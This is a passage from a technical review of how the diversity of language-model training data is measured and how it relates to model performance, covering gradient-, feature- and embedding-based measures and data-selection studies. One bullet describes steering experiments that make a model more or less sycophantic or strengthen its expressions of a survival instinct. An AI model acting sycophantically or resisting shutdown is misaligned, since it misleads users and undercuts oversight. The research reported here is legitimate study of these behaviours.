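| DiversePersona | 50,000 | 42.1 | about 88 | 31.2 |

G-Vendi ranks DiverseReason first at both sample sizes, which matches the models' performance. Embedding-based scores favour DiversePersona among the smaller samples and show almost no difference among the larger ones. Training on 10,000 problems from DiverseReason worked better than training on 50,000 from DiversePersona.

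This is a more serious problem for persona prompting than the small gains in wording diversity that Kambhatla and colleagues found, because here the personas did not make up for a lack of different problems. However, 100 example problems also cover fewer mathematical subjects and difficulty levels than 10,000 do, so reasoning patterns may not account for the whole gap.

### Filling sparse regions

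Prismatic Synthesis, the method that gives Jung's paper its title, uses gradients to decide which generated samples to keep. It repeats three steps:

1. Cluster the gradients of the existing samples, with one cluster for every 100 samples.
2. Have a language model write new problems based on five random existing ones.
3. Keep only new problems whose gradients fall in the smaller half of the clusters.

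With 94,000 maths problems to start from, the first round would have 940 clusters, and a new problem would have to fall in one of the 470 smallest to be kept. The researchers also had a model solve each problem three times and required at least two matching answers. The resulting dataset, *PrismMath*, has one million problems and solutions. They built an NLI dataset of 515,000 samples in a similar way.

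| Training data | Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PrismMath | 32-billion-parameter model | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek's own data (R1-Distill-7B) | 671-billion-parameter model | 72.8 |
| OpenThinker2 | 671-billion-parameter model | 72.4 |

These are averages over seven maths benchmarks for seven-billion-parameter models, which were strong for their size in early 2025. In NLI, the new dataset led to an average accuracy of 74.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for the best existing mixture, which was almost twice as large. Neither result isolates the effect of diversity, because the datasets also differ in problems, solutions and filters.

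In a separate, more informative comparison of generation methods, performance with ordinary prompting levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 problems. Persona prompting gave the best results below 5,000 problems, but then levelled off at about the same performance as ordinary prompting. With Prismatic Synthesis, performance was still rising at 100,000 problems.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, tested whether maximising G-Vendi directly selects good pretraining data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from two web collections, DCLM and FineWeb. Their method raised the G-Vendi of a 500,000-document subset by 489 compared with a random subset, while removing texts with similar embeddings raised it by 7. Average performance improved by only 0.4 points on DCLM and 0.5 on FineWeb.

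Selecting for both diversity and quality worked better, beating random selection by 1.5 and 1.4 points and selection for quality alone by 1.0 and 1.9 points. Quality therefore does not explain the whole gain. Jung's group warns that G-Vendi predicts performance only when quality is similar, and that it cannot be used alone to compare datasets from different sources.

Length may also play a part. Lee and colleagues computed gradients from at most the first 768 tokens of each document, but the documents their method selected still averaged 1,482 tokens, compared with 1,230 in a random sample. They think the difference probably comes from the dataset's natural diversity, because the same limit applied to every document.

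Gradients take more compute than embeddings because each sample requires a backward pass through the proxy as well as a forward one. Lee's group reduced the computation by using only the proxy's last two layers. For Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the resulting similarities correlated at 0.93 with those from the full gradients. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the proxy in Jung's experiments, the correlation was only 0.26 with two layers but 0.92 with three, so the shortcut needs to be checked for each new proxy.

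Developers of reasoning models now filter data by related methods. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that such a filter increased the typical distance between gradients by 35% for medical data and 14% for maths. The medical distances averaged more than 3, which is impossible for vectors of length 1, so they evidently depend on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. Part of the increase could therefore come from samples that are harder for the model to predict.

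### Feature Activation Coverage

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measure diversity by what a model represents internally when it processes a text. At each token, a layer of the model produces a vector of *activations* (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Any one of these numbers rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite these vectors as combinations of a few *features* from a much larger set. Many of these features correspond to concepts, such as theft or cheating in exams.

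The autoencoder first computes feature activations *z* from a vector **x**, then reconstructs the vector from them:

*z* = ReLU(**x***W*),  **x̂** = *zW*ᵀ

Here *W* is a table of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes the reconstruction **x̂** as close to **x** as possible. The researchers' version has 65,536 features and keeps only the 20 strongest at each token. A feature's activation for a whole text is its highest value across the text's tokens.

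Most features are unrelated to a given task, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, choose the relevant ones. For each feature, they collected the ten passages that activate it most strongly. GPT-4o-mini described what the passages had in common and rated how relevant the feature was to the task. For toxicity detection, it accepted a feature that responds to questions about whom to rob and rejected one that responds to the word "According".

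*Feature Activation Coverage*, or FAC, compares a dataset with a large *anchor set* of texts from the task's domain:

FAC = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in the anchor set

A feature is active if at least one text activates it above a threshold. If the anchor set activates eight relevant features and the dataset activates only six of them, FAC is 0.75. FAC is thus a reference-based measure. Like facility location, it does not measure balance and never falls when garbled text is added.

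FAC depends strongly on the threshold. One synthetic dataset for toxicity detection had a FAC of 81.8% with a threshold of 0 and 45.8% with a threshold of 1, so scores are comparable only at the same threshold.

FAC has the advantage of identifying which features a dataset lacks. An earlier method, *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), used features to choose varied samples from an existing collection, but selection cannot supply features that the whole collection lacks. *Less is Enough* generates new texts for each missing feature. A language model first writes several texts from the feature's description. The texts with the strongest and weakest activation then become examples in a second prompt, and the method keeps only new texts that activate the feature above the threshold.

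### Results on four tasks

Li and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- *Toxicity detection*: classifying user requests as toxic or harmless. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 7 for random guessing.
- *Reward modelling*: predicting which of two answers people prefer.
- *Behaviour steering*: changing a model's activations to make it more or less sycophantic, or to strengthen or weaken its expressions of a survival instinct. The score is the difference in accuracy between steering in the two directions.
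- *Instruction following*: the share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of GPT-4-Turbo.

| Task | Baseline | Prismatic Synthesis | Best other synthesis method | FAC-guided synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 39.0 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Reward modelling | 62.9 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Steering, sycophancy | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering, survival instinct | −2.0 | 16.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
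| Instruction following | 1.8 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

FAC-guided synthesis did best on every task. Every synthesis method had the same number of samples per task: 200 for toxicity detection, 300 for reward modelling, 2,000 for instruction following and about three for steering. These numbers suit a method that writes one text per missing feature better than they suit Prismatic Synthesis, which relies on repeatedly clustering a large pool. The comparison does not show which method would be better with a million samples.

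The gains were much smaller on tasks that require long reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points in three models, and results on a programming benchmark improved by at most 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that features from a single layer may not capture reasoning that involves many layers.

For toxicity detection, FAC had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with performance across synthetic datasets, depending on the analysis. Several common measures had negative correlations on the same task:

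| Measure | Pearson correlation with toxicity detection |
|---|---|
| FAC | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| 2-gram entropy | 0.57 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.33 |
| Distinct-1 | −0.58 |
| Distinct-2 of part-of-speech tags | −0.66 |

More varied wording went along with worse toxicity classifiers, perhaps because much of the variation was unrelated to toxicity. Measures based on embeddings had weak and inconsistent correlations. These results are for the toxicity task alone. On the other tasks, FAC's correlation was 0.85 for reward modelling, 0.88 and 0.79 for the two steering tasks, and 0.72 for instruction following. The steering values deserve little weight because the two behaviours had only five and seven missing features.

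FAC also has an advantage over the other measures in this comparison because it uses information about the task. The anchor set shows which texts belong to the domain, and GPT-4o-mini removes features irrelevant to the task. Distinct-1 uses neither. A fairer comparison is with coverage of an anchor set in another space, which the researchers tested by generating texts for under-represented clusters of the model's ordinary activations. This raised the toxicity score from 39.0 to only 45.6. Generating texts for random autoencoder features raised it to 50.6, and targeting the missing relevant features raised it to 62.6. About half of the improvement therefore came from using the autoencoder's features at all, and the other half from choosing relevant ones that were missing.

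The most direct evidence that coverage matters comes from an experiment that varied the share of missing features that the new texts covered. When the researchers trained only the final classification layer, the toxicity score was 45.6 with 30% of the features, 46.6 with 60% and 49.1 with all of them. The score also rose with coverage when every dataset had 200 samples, so the number of samples does not explain the trend.

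### Dependence on the autoencoder and the chosen features

Training the autoencoder took about 4.4 hours on four H100 GPUs. This is a modest amount of compute for a laboratory, since the autoencoder can be reused for other tasks, but it is still far more than counting n-grams takes. Varying the autoencoder's size or the number of active features per token changed the toxicity score by at most about three points.

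The features themselves may be less stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh and Mathai, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, only 2% of features had a strict match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Li's group used about 113 million tokens. Training a new autoencoder could therefore produce a different list of missing features and a different FAC for the same dataset, even if the new list was just as useful for generating data.

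The list of missing features seems to be useful for more than one model. When Li and colleagues generated toxicity data from Llama's missing features, the score also rose by 19.6 points for a Mistral model and by 16.8 for a Qwen model. The Qwen model improved more with Llama's features than with its own.

GPT-4o-mini's choice of features is another possible source of error. Two graduate-level annotators reviewed samples of the features it had selected and agreed that 84% to 86% were relevant, depending on the task, and 4% to 6% were irrelevant. The rest were unclear. The annotators saw only features that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, so they could not identify relevant ones it had rejected. When the researchers reversed 20% of the relevance labels, the toxicity score fell from 62.6 to 59.7. Replacing 20% of the feature descriptions with those of other features lowered it to 58.9, about the same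 as the best competing method.

The researchers who invented G-Vendi and FAC also ran the main tests of these measures and chose the datasets, settings and competing measures. Independent work has so far tested parts of the case for gradients. Jiao and Xiong, who did not work on G-Vendi, compared three influence-based methods of selecting samples. The method that picks samples by their individual gradients produced the least varied groups, and it did worse on text-generation tasks than methods that also considered how samples relate to one another. *Spokes* is less independent, because Yejin Choi co-wrote both it and *Prismatic Synthesis*.

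## Which measures predict the performance of the trained model

The tests of G-Vendi and Feature Activation Coverage each compared one new measure with a few others. For instruction tuning, Yang and colleagues compared their own measure with 11 existing ones.

Their pool held about 396,000 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between internet users and ChatGPT, and from UltraChat and WizardLM, which are mostly model-written. From this pool and two smaller collections they built 53 training sets of 10,000 samples each, in several ways:

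- *Random* choice from the whole pool, or from a single source.
- *K-means*: equal numbers from each cluster of the pool.
- *K-Center-Greedy*: always add the sample farthest from those already chosen.
- *Repr Filter*: accept random samples only if they are not too similar to any chosen one.
- *QDIT*: the facility location method of Bukharin and colleagues, without its quality ratings.
- *Farthest*: take the samples with the largest total distance to all others.
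- *Duplicates*: take between 1 and 5,000 samples and copy them until there are 10,000.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 2024 model LLaMA-3-8B on each set. GPT-4 judged the models' answers on two benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval. The researchers converted each benchmark's results to standard deviations from the mean and added the two values for each model. They repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 training sets. The table gives the average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations between each measure and this combined score.

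| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi Score (order 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Sum of Euclidean distances | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius | 0.84 | 0.48 |
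| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum (new) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The negative result for the type-token ratio is weaker evidence about vocabulary diversity than it seems. Yang's group computed the ratio from 30 random tokens of each sample and averaged over the samples, so it measures repetition within samples but not between them. The ratio was 0.869 for 500 samples copied 20 times each and 0.870 for a random selection with no deliberate copies. Distinct-n, computed over the whole dataset, would have clearly distinguished the two.

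Embedding-based measures each tended to favour training sets selected by a similar criterion. Distance measures overrated K-Center-Greedy and Repr Filter, which pick widely separated samples, and underrated QDIT and k-means, which follow the pool's distribution more closely. Facility location and partition entropy had the opposite bias. Some distance measures also handled duplicates poorly. The sum of cosine distances gave 100 samples copied 100 times the same score as a random selection, and the nearest-neighbour distance gave about the same score to 50 samples copied 200 times as to 5,000 samples copied twice.

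This bias explains why facility location failed to predict performance on Qwen. The training set selected by K-Center-Greedy produced the best Qwen model but had the lowest facility location score. The scores in the paper's tables behave like sums of similarities, so higher means better coverage. With LLaMA, heavily duplicated sets had poor coverage and poor performance, which kept the correlation high, but with Qwen, some duplicated sets scored slightly above a random selection.

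The Vendi Scores in the paper run into the millions, which is impossible for 10,000 samples. The similarity matrix was apparently not divided by the number of samples. This does not change the correlations, since all sets have the same size. With the division, the LLaMA scores are plausible, at about 1 for a single sample copied 10,000 times, 50 for 100 samples copied 100 times, and 1,610 for a random selection. The Vendi Score therefore detects copies well. It is less accurate among high-scoring sets, where K-Center-Greedy scores 2,530 and k-means about 1,700, although the LLaMA models trained on these sets performed equally well.

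### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to correct these errors. It adds up the *novelty* of every sample, which is a weighted sum of its distances to all the others:

novelty(*i*) = Σⱼ (1/*r*ᵢⱼ)^α · σⱼ^β · *d*ᵢⱼ

The first weight depends on *r*ᵢⱼ, the rank of sample *j* among the neighbours of sample *i*. When α is 1, the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓. Sets A and B from the section on distances, {0, 0, 3, 3} and {0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6}, have the same mean pairwise distance. With α = 1 and no second weight, A scores 10 and B scores 12.4. A scores lower because each of its texts has a copy as its nearest neighbour. Its score still includes the distance between its two pairs, which the Chamfer distance leaves out.

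The second weight, σⱼ, depends on local density, which is 1 divided by the sum of the distances from sample *j* to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. Suppose a maths problem has ten neighbours at a distance of 0.1, and a travel question has ten at 0.4. Their densities are 1 and 0.25. Raising these to the power β = 0.5 gives weights of 1 and 0.5, so a given distance to the maths problem counts twice as much as the same distance to the travel question. The argument for this weight is that maths and code samples lie close together in embedding space even when they teach different things. But a region can also be dense because the pool contains many near-copies, and then redundant samples get more weight. Because density is computed from the pool, NovelSum is also not a purely intrinsic measure.

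The researchers varied both exponents on the LLaMA training sets. The last row is the plain sum of cosine distances.

| α (nearness) | β (density) | Pearson | Spearman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Nearness accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it alone raises the correlation from 0.76 to 0.91, above all 11 existing measures. Adding density as well raises the correlation by another 0.06 at the chosen setting but lowers it by 0.15 if β is 1. Without the nearness weight, density lowers the correlation. Using 20 neighbours instead of ten to estimate density made no difference, while replacing cosine with Euclidean distance lowered the average correlation to 0.90.

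### Selection strategies and random choice

If NovelSum predicts performance, then selecting samples to maximise it should produce a better model. *NovelSelect* does this by adding samples one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest novelty relative to those already chosen. Over three runs with LLaMA, it beat the other strategies on both benchmarks.

| Strategy | Combined score | AlpacaEval | MT-bench |
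|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSelect | 1.55 | 78.07 | 6.47 |
| K-means | 1.32 | 75.46 | 6.33 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 1.31 | 75.30 | 6.33 |
| QDIT | 1.25 | 75.91 | 6.21 |
| Random | 1.20 | 75.47 | 6.18 |
| Repr Filter | 1.05 | 72.57 | 6.17 |

The gain over random selection is 2.6 points on AlpacaEval, which has 805 questions. The sampling error of a single score near 75% is about 1.5 points, so the result is promising but not decisive. Selection took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, the same time as one fine-tuning run on 10,000 samples. Embedding the pool took up to two more hours, but the embeddings are reusable.

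Random choice belongs in that table because many more complex methods have failed to beat it reliably. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared four selection strategies with random subsets in more than 60 configurations, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on samples from four instruction collections. No strategy beat random choice consistently across the benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the only one that did was DEITA, which combines quality ratings with a check that each new sample differs from those already chosen. The Cherry strategy was the best on the Dolly collection with 5,000 samples and the worst with 10,000. It could also cost more than it saved. Scoring the 52,000 Alpaca samples cost about $111 in rented computing, while training on all of them cost about $16.

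Data selection strategies did no better with larger pools of data. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on the million samples in OpenHermes 2.5 and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They chose 10,000 samples with each method, made five random selections for comparison, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on the selected data. No method was significantly better than random choice (*p*-values from 0.30 to 0.92).

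On OpenHermes, the Llama averages ranged from 51.6 to 54.0 across the five random selections, and the Qwen averages from 57.0 to 59.3. A strategy that beats one random selection by two points may therefore only have beaten an unusually weak one. But with so few scores, the significance test could easily miss a real gain of one point.

Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality in such pools. Selecting by cross-entropy, which measures how hard a text is for the model to predict, gave Llama an average of 47.6 on OpenHermes. Choosing the highest-scoring samples within each k-means cluster instead raised the average to 52.5. The same change helped two other quality methods little or not at all on Qwen. Clustering thus made up for the harm done by selecting on cross-entropy alone, but it did not improve on random selection, whose range includes 52.5.

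*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found the same pattern for five other criteria, which score how difficult a sample is for a model. It reports that random selection was consistently competitive and often best, and that most performance curves had levelled off by the time a model had seen half of the data.

Two papers report exceptions. *H-MSAE* (2026) selects 50,000 of 939,000 instructions by quality and by coverage of features from a sparse autoencoder. Models trained on this selection outperformed those trained on a random selection or on the full pool at three model scales, with larger gains on benchmarks that rely on subjective judgement. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports gains over the best competing method of 2% to 3% on LLaMA3-8B and 1% to 2% on Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 samples from each of three pools. Both methods were tested by the people who developed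 them, as was NovelSelect.

Selection has a clearer advantage when the developer knows the target task, but that is a different problem. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang et al., 2025) selected 10,000 samples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 5.8 million. The best method, which picks samples whose internal representations resemble those of a few task examples, averaged 50.5, compared with about 41 for random choice. Several other methods did worse than random choice, and four of seven methods got worse when the pool grew. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) found that random subsets often matched or beat those chosen by popular targeted methods, especially when the subsets were larger.

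### Instructions, answers and length

Yang's group embedded each sample as a whole, whereas Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, treated instructions and answers separately. They started from 117,000 instructions and had a version of Llama-3.1-70B write all the answers, so that quality would vary less. For both the instructions and the answers, they then built series of training sets that ranged from the least to the most diverse in topics, descriptive tags or tokens. A series usually consisted of seven sets with the same number of samples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set and had another model compare its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random samples.

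Performance rose with the diversity of topics and tags, and most strongly with the diversity of tokens in the answers. More varied tokens in the instructions went along with lower scores. Answers and instructions may differ in this way because fine-tuning normally trains the model to predict only the answers.

Among the measures computed afterwards, Self-BLEU had the strongest correlation with model performance for instructions, at 0.42. For answers, token entropy reached 0.58, but average length, which is not a measure of diversity, was a better predictor at 0.73. Similarly, Xia's group found that taking long samples from each cluster gave Llama average scores of 56.2 and 55.5 on their two pools, higher than every other selection method they tried.

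To control for length, Li and colleagues built sets whose answers all had about 500 tokens. Performance still rose with token diversity, so length cannot explain the whole relationship. But the clear positive trend disappeared when they counted whole words instead of the model's tokens. This casts some doubt on the finding, because a real benefit of varied wording should not depend so heavily on how the text is split.

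### Pretraining on synthetic text

*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) reports the main pretraining experiment that deliberately varied the diversity of synthetic text. The experiment trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, on 34 billion tokens of real text mixed with synthetic text.

They also proposed a measure, the *LLM cluster score*, in which a language model does the clustering:

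1. Show the model small random groups of texts, 100 times, and have it propose criteria for telling them apart.
2. Draw ten random texts and have the model sort them into clusters by these criteria, with a reason for each cluster.
3. Have the model check the clusters and discard the unreasonable ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 draws and average the results.

The score is

*D* = (1/*N*) · Σ *C*ᵢ/*S*ᵢ

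where *N* is the number of draws, *C*ᵢ the number of clusters in draw *i*, and *S*ᵢ the number of texts per cluster. If ten texts form five clusters of two, the draw scores 5/2, or 2.5. Ten clusters of one text each would score 10. When no text is left over, *S* equals 10/*C*, so the draw scores *C*²/10, and twice as many clusters give four times the score. The score is therefore not an effective number, and a dataset with double the score of another is not twice as diverse.

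Chen's group extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and, in most experiments, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write texts about them. They varied four things:

- *Topics and texts per topic.* With 300,000 topics, models did better than with 100,000. Going from 10 to 20 or 30 texts per topic helped at first, but then the benefit levelled off or reversed.
- *Prompts.* Asking for several styles, such as textbook, blog post or how-to guide, improved performance, and so did adding a persona as the intended reader. Combining several topics in one prompt lowered the score again.
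- *Generators.* Text from GPT-4o scored higher and trained better models than text from GPT-3.5, and Llama-3.1-8B did better than Mistral-7B.
- *Share of synthetic text.* Accuracy rose as the weight of the synthetic part grew from 1 to 20 billion tokens, then fell markedly above 34 billion.

In the first two experiments, average accuracy on eight benchmarks followed the cluster score closely, while older measures such as the compression ratio and n-gram diversity contradicted one another. Diversity had a larger effect after the models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. As diversity rose, the smaller model's pretraining results levelled off, but its results after fine-tuning kept improving.

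The results on personas fit the view that they can improve a dataset that already has varied content but cannot replace that content. Chen's personas, which helped, were added to hundreds of thousands of topics. In the maths experiment by Jung and colleagues, 10,000 personas did not make up for having only 100 example problems.

The other two experiments are weaker evidence about diversity because they changed more than diversity. A better generator also writes more accurate text. In the last experiment, the synthetic text was always the same 12.9 billion tokens, so increasing its share meant repeating the same texts more often and giving less weight to real ones.

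The cluster score differed between the datasets, but repeated topics can hardly explain the differences. Of the 5,000 random draws of ten texts, only about two would contain texts that share a topic if the dataset has 100,000 topics, and fewer than one if it has 300,000. Raising the number of texts per topic from 10 to 30 barely changes these figures. The differences could come from the criteria, which the model writes anew for each dataset, or from style. The score may still have predicted performance in these experiments, but this does not show that it measures the redundancy it is meant to find.

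### Function calls

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) tested diversity in a more current use of language models. In *function calling*, a model answers a request by choosing a function from a list, such as a stock price lookup, and filling in its arguments, such as the company and the date. The researchers observed that synthetic examples favour a few common arguments. For example, most currency arguments in the existing dataset ToolAce are US dollars.

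Their method uses diversity measures during generation. A language model proposes several candidates, a filter removes the invalid ones, and the method keeps those that would raise the measures most if added to the existing examples. The model receives the scores and writes new instructions for the next round. For requests, the method combines eight measures, including the compression ratio, the Chamfer distance and the Vendi Score. It ranks the candidates by each measure and merges the rankings to avoid adding numbers on different scales.

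The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on their 1,793 examples and on samples of the same size from ToolAce and from APIGen, another synthetic dataset. The table shows accuracy on part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. None of the three training sets came from this benchmark.

| Test category | Diverse set | ToolAce | APIGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 82.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
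| Several functions to choose from | 91.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Several calls, several functions | 80.0 | 55.0 | 83.5 |
| No suitable function | 92.9 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.8 | 77.1 |

The overall gain of more than seven points is statistically significant, though the model was slightly worse at recognising when no function fits. When tested on either competitor's data, it beat the model trained on the other competitor's data by about four points.

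The datasets differed much less in diversity than this gain would suggest. On measures that the method had not optimised, the diverse set scored 0.971 for semantic spread, compared with 0.954 for a paraphrased version of ToolAce and 0.952 for APIGen, while ToolAce scored slightly higher on cluster entropy. The new examples also differ in ways unrelated to diversity. Each one lists unsuitable functions that closely resemble the right one, which makes the training harder and more realistic, and APIGen has no examples where one call uses the result of another. Training on data from the same pipeline with the diversity step switched off would separate the effect of diversity from the effects of these other differences.

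### The correlations side by side

The function-calling study compares three training sets and does not report a correlation. The table lists the studies that relate a measure to performance across more datasets, including three studies from earlier sections.

| Training task | Measure and correlation | Datasets | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, LLaMA (Yang and colleagues) | NovelSum 0.97, Vendi Score 0.78 (averages of Pearson and Spearman) | 53 | size, and for most sets the pool |
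| Instructions, Qwen (Yang and colleagues) | NovelSum 0.90, Vendi Score 0.60 (the same averages) | 25 | size, and for most sets the pool |
| Instructions, Llama-2 (*From Macro to Micro*) | entropy of answers 0.58, length of answers 0.73 (Pearson) | about 42 | size, pool, writer of the answers |
| Pretraining (Chen and colleagues) | LLM cluster score, rising trend line without a coefficient | 12 in the two main experiments | real text, weight of the synthetic text within each experiment |
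| Maths reasoning (Jung and colleagues) | G-Vendi 0.90 (Spearman) | 300, shared with the next row | size, generator |
| Language inference (Jung and colleagues) | G-Vendi 0.89 (Spearman) | see above | size, generator |
| Toxicity detection (*Less is Enough*) | Feature Activation Coverage 0.93 to 0.95 (Pearson) | sets from several synthesis methods | size in the main comparison |
| School maths (*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*) | diversity score 0.97 (Pearson) | 7 | size, generator, source of the seeds |

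One cannot rank the measures by comparing rows, because each study has its own range of diversity, its own tests and its own kind of correlation. In nearly every row, the researchers' own new measure also has the highest value. Comparisons within a study are more useful, and in these a few existing measures do well across settings. Of the 11 existing measures that Yang's group tested, cluster inertia had the highest correlation on Qwen and the third highest on LLaMA. It was also the best geometry-based measure in the text part of EmbDivBench. None of these training experiments included Graph Entropy, which ranked first in that part of EmbDivBench.

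### What a high correlation proves

The correlation of 0.97 over 53 datasets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the datasets are far from independent. The runs that Yang's group lists add up to 53 only if they include three NovelSelect runs, which the paper excludes from the correlations, so the true number may be 50. Of these, 24 consist of deliberate duplicates. The rest come from a few strategies, most of them run three times. The three QDIT runs use the same samples and differ only in the random seed for training.

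If each strategy, source and level of duplication is counted once, about 20 different conditions remain. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.78 from 20 independent points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.91. That interval includes the LLaMA results of all nine embedding-based and coverage measures other than NovelSum, so their order in the table could easily be due to chance. NovelSum's lead on LLaMA is too large to be explained by chance.

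The duplicates also widen the range of scores. A model trained on 100 samples copied 100 times had a combined score of −1.35 with LLaMA, while the five main strategies that draw on the whole pool scored between 1.05 and 1.32. Any measure that detects massive copying gets much of its correlation from that gap. Developers rarely need a measure for that, and more often have to choose between reasonable datasets. The next table therefore gives the Spearman correlations for those five strategies only (random, k-means, K-Center-Greedy, Repr Filter and QDIT), calculated from the averages in the paper.

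| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Vendi Score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Five points are too few for any of these values to be significant. But the Vendi Score barely predicts performance for one model and predicts it slightly better than NovelSum for another. This difference is unexpected given the overall correlations of 0.78 and 0.60.

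NovelSum also had the advantage of adjustable settings. The ablations show that its correlation on the LLaMA data depends strongly on both exponents, and the researchers report no separate LLaMA runs confirming their choice. The Qwen result of 0.90 is a fairer test because it uses a different model and embeddings, although the pool and strategies are mostly the same. A fully independent test would use new pools and exponents fixed beforehand.

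Differences in quality are a further problem. Yang's group removed short and odd samples but used no quality filter, assuming that average quality would then be similar. This is plausible for selections from one pool, but less so for the sets from Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote, and Alpaca, which an early ChatGPT-era pipeline generated. Models trained on these sets scored −0.14 and 0.07, compared with 1.20 for random choice from the main pool. Some of this difference probably reflects the quality or length of the answers, the kind of outside factor that Su and colleagues warn about.

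The choice of test also matters, because a measure that predicts results on one benchmark may not predict them on another. Diddee and Ippolito found almost no agreement about which selected training sets were best between AlpacaEval and IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed the instructions. At the largest selection size, sets that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Other studies use the loss on test data instead of a benchmark score. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), for example, relates Distinct-5 to test loss on question answering and story completion. Nayak and colleagues found that loss and benchmark scores can diverge. In one of their comparisons, samples chosen by text embeddings gave better results on four of five tasks than samples chosen by gradients, even though the loss on examples of the tasks was much higher.

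A measure may predict performance well among existing datasets but less well once someone optimises for it. NovelSelect raised NovelSum to 0.762, above the previous high of 0.693. A straight line through the ten averages that the paper reports for LLaMA would predict a combined score of about 2.1 at that value, but the actual score was 1.55. The model still improved, so the measure remained useful, but the gain was smaller than predicted. The same happened with G-Vendi in *Spokes*, where a very large increase in the score improved average performance by half a point or less.

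Both results suggest that added diversity improves performance more when diversity is low. With LLaMA, going from 100 copied samples to a random selection raised the combined score by 2.55, and going from there to NovelSelect raised it by another 0.35. With Qwen, random selection raised the score by 1.30 and the best strategy raised it by another 0.58, so careful selection accounted for a larger share of the gain. Increasing diversity further does not always improve performance, and in some experiments performance fell.

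## When more diversity harms the trained model

The claim that diversity can harm a model means that raising a dataset's measured diversity past some point lowers performance when the number of samples, the model and the training procedure stay the same. A study that also changes the dataset's size cannot test this directly, because size also affects performance.

An example shows how this decline can happen. Suppose that after training on *n* samples of one kind of text, a model's error rate on that kind is 10/√*n*, and that training on one kind doesn't reduce its error rate on another. A developer divides 10,000 samples between recipes and tenancy agreements. The last two columns give the model's average error on a test with 10% tenancy agreements and on a test with 50%.

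| Tenancy agreements in training data | Effective number of kinds | Error, 10% test | Error, 50% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 19.0% | 55.0% |
| 19% | 1.63 | 12.3% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 14.1% | 14.1% |

On the 10% test, the error is lowest when tenancy agreements make up about 19% of the training data. More diversity than that raises the error, whereas on the 50% test the same increases only lower it.

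A decline of this kind has four possible causes:

- *Drift*: the added variety lies outside the target task and takes the place of relevant samples, as in the example.
- *Lower quality*: the more varied samples contain more mistakes.
- *Too few examples of each kind*: if 10,000 samples cover 5,000 kinds, the model sees each kind only twice.
- *Too small a model*: the model cannot fit such a wide range of texts, although a larger one could.

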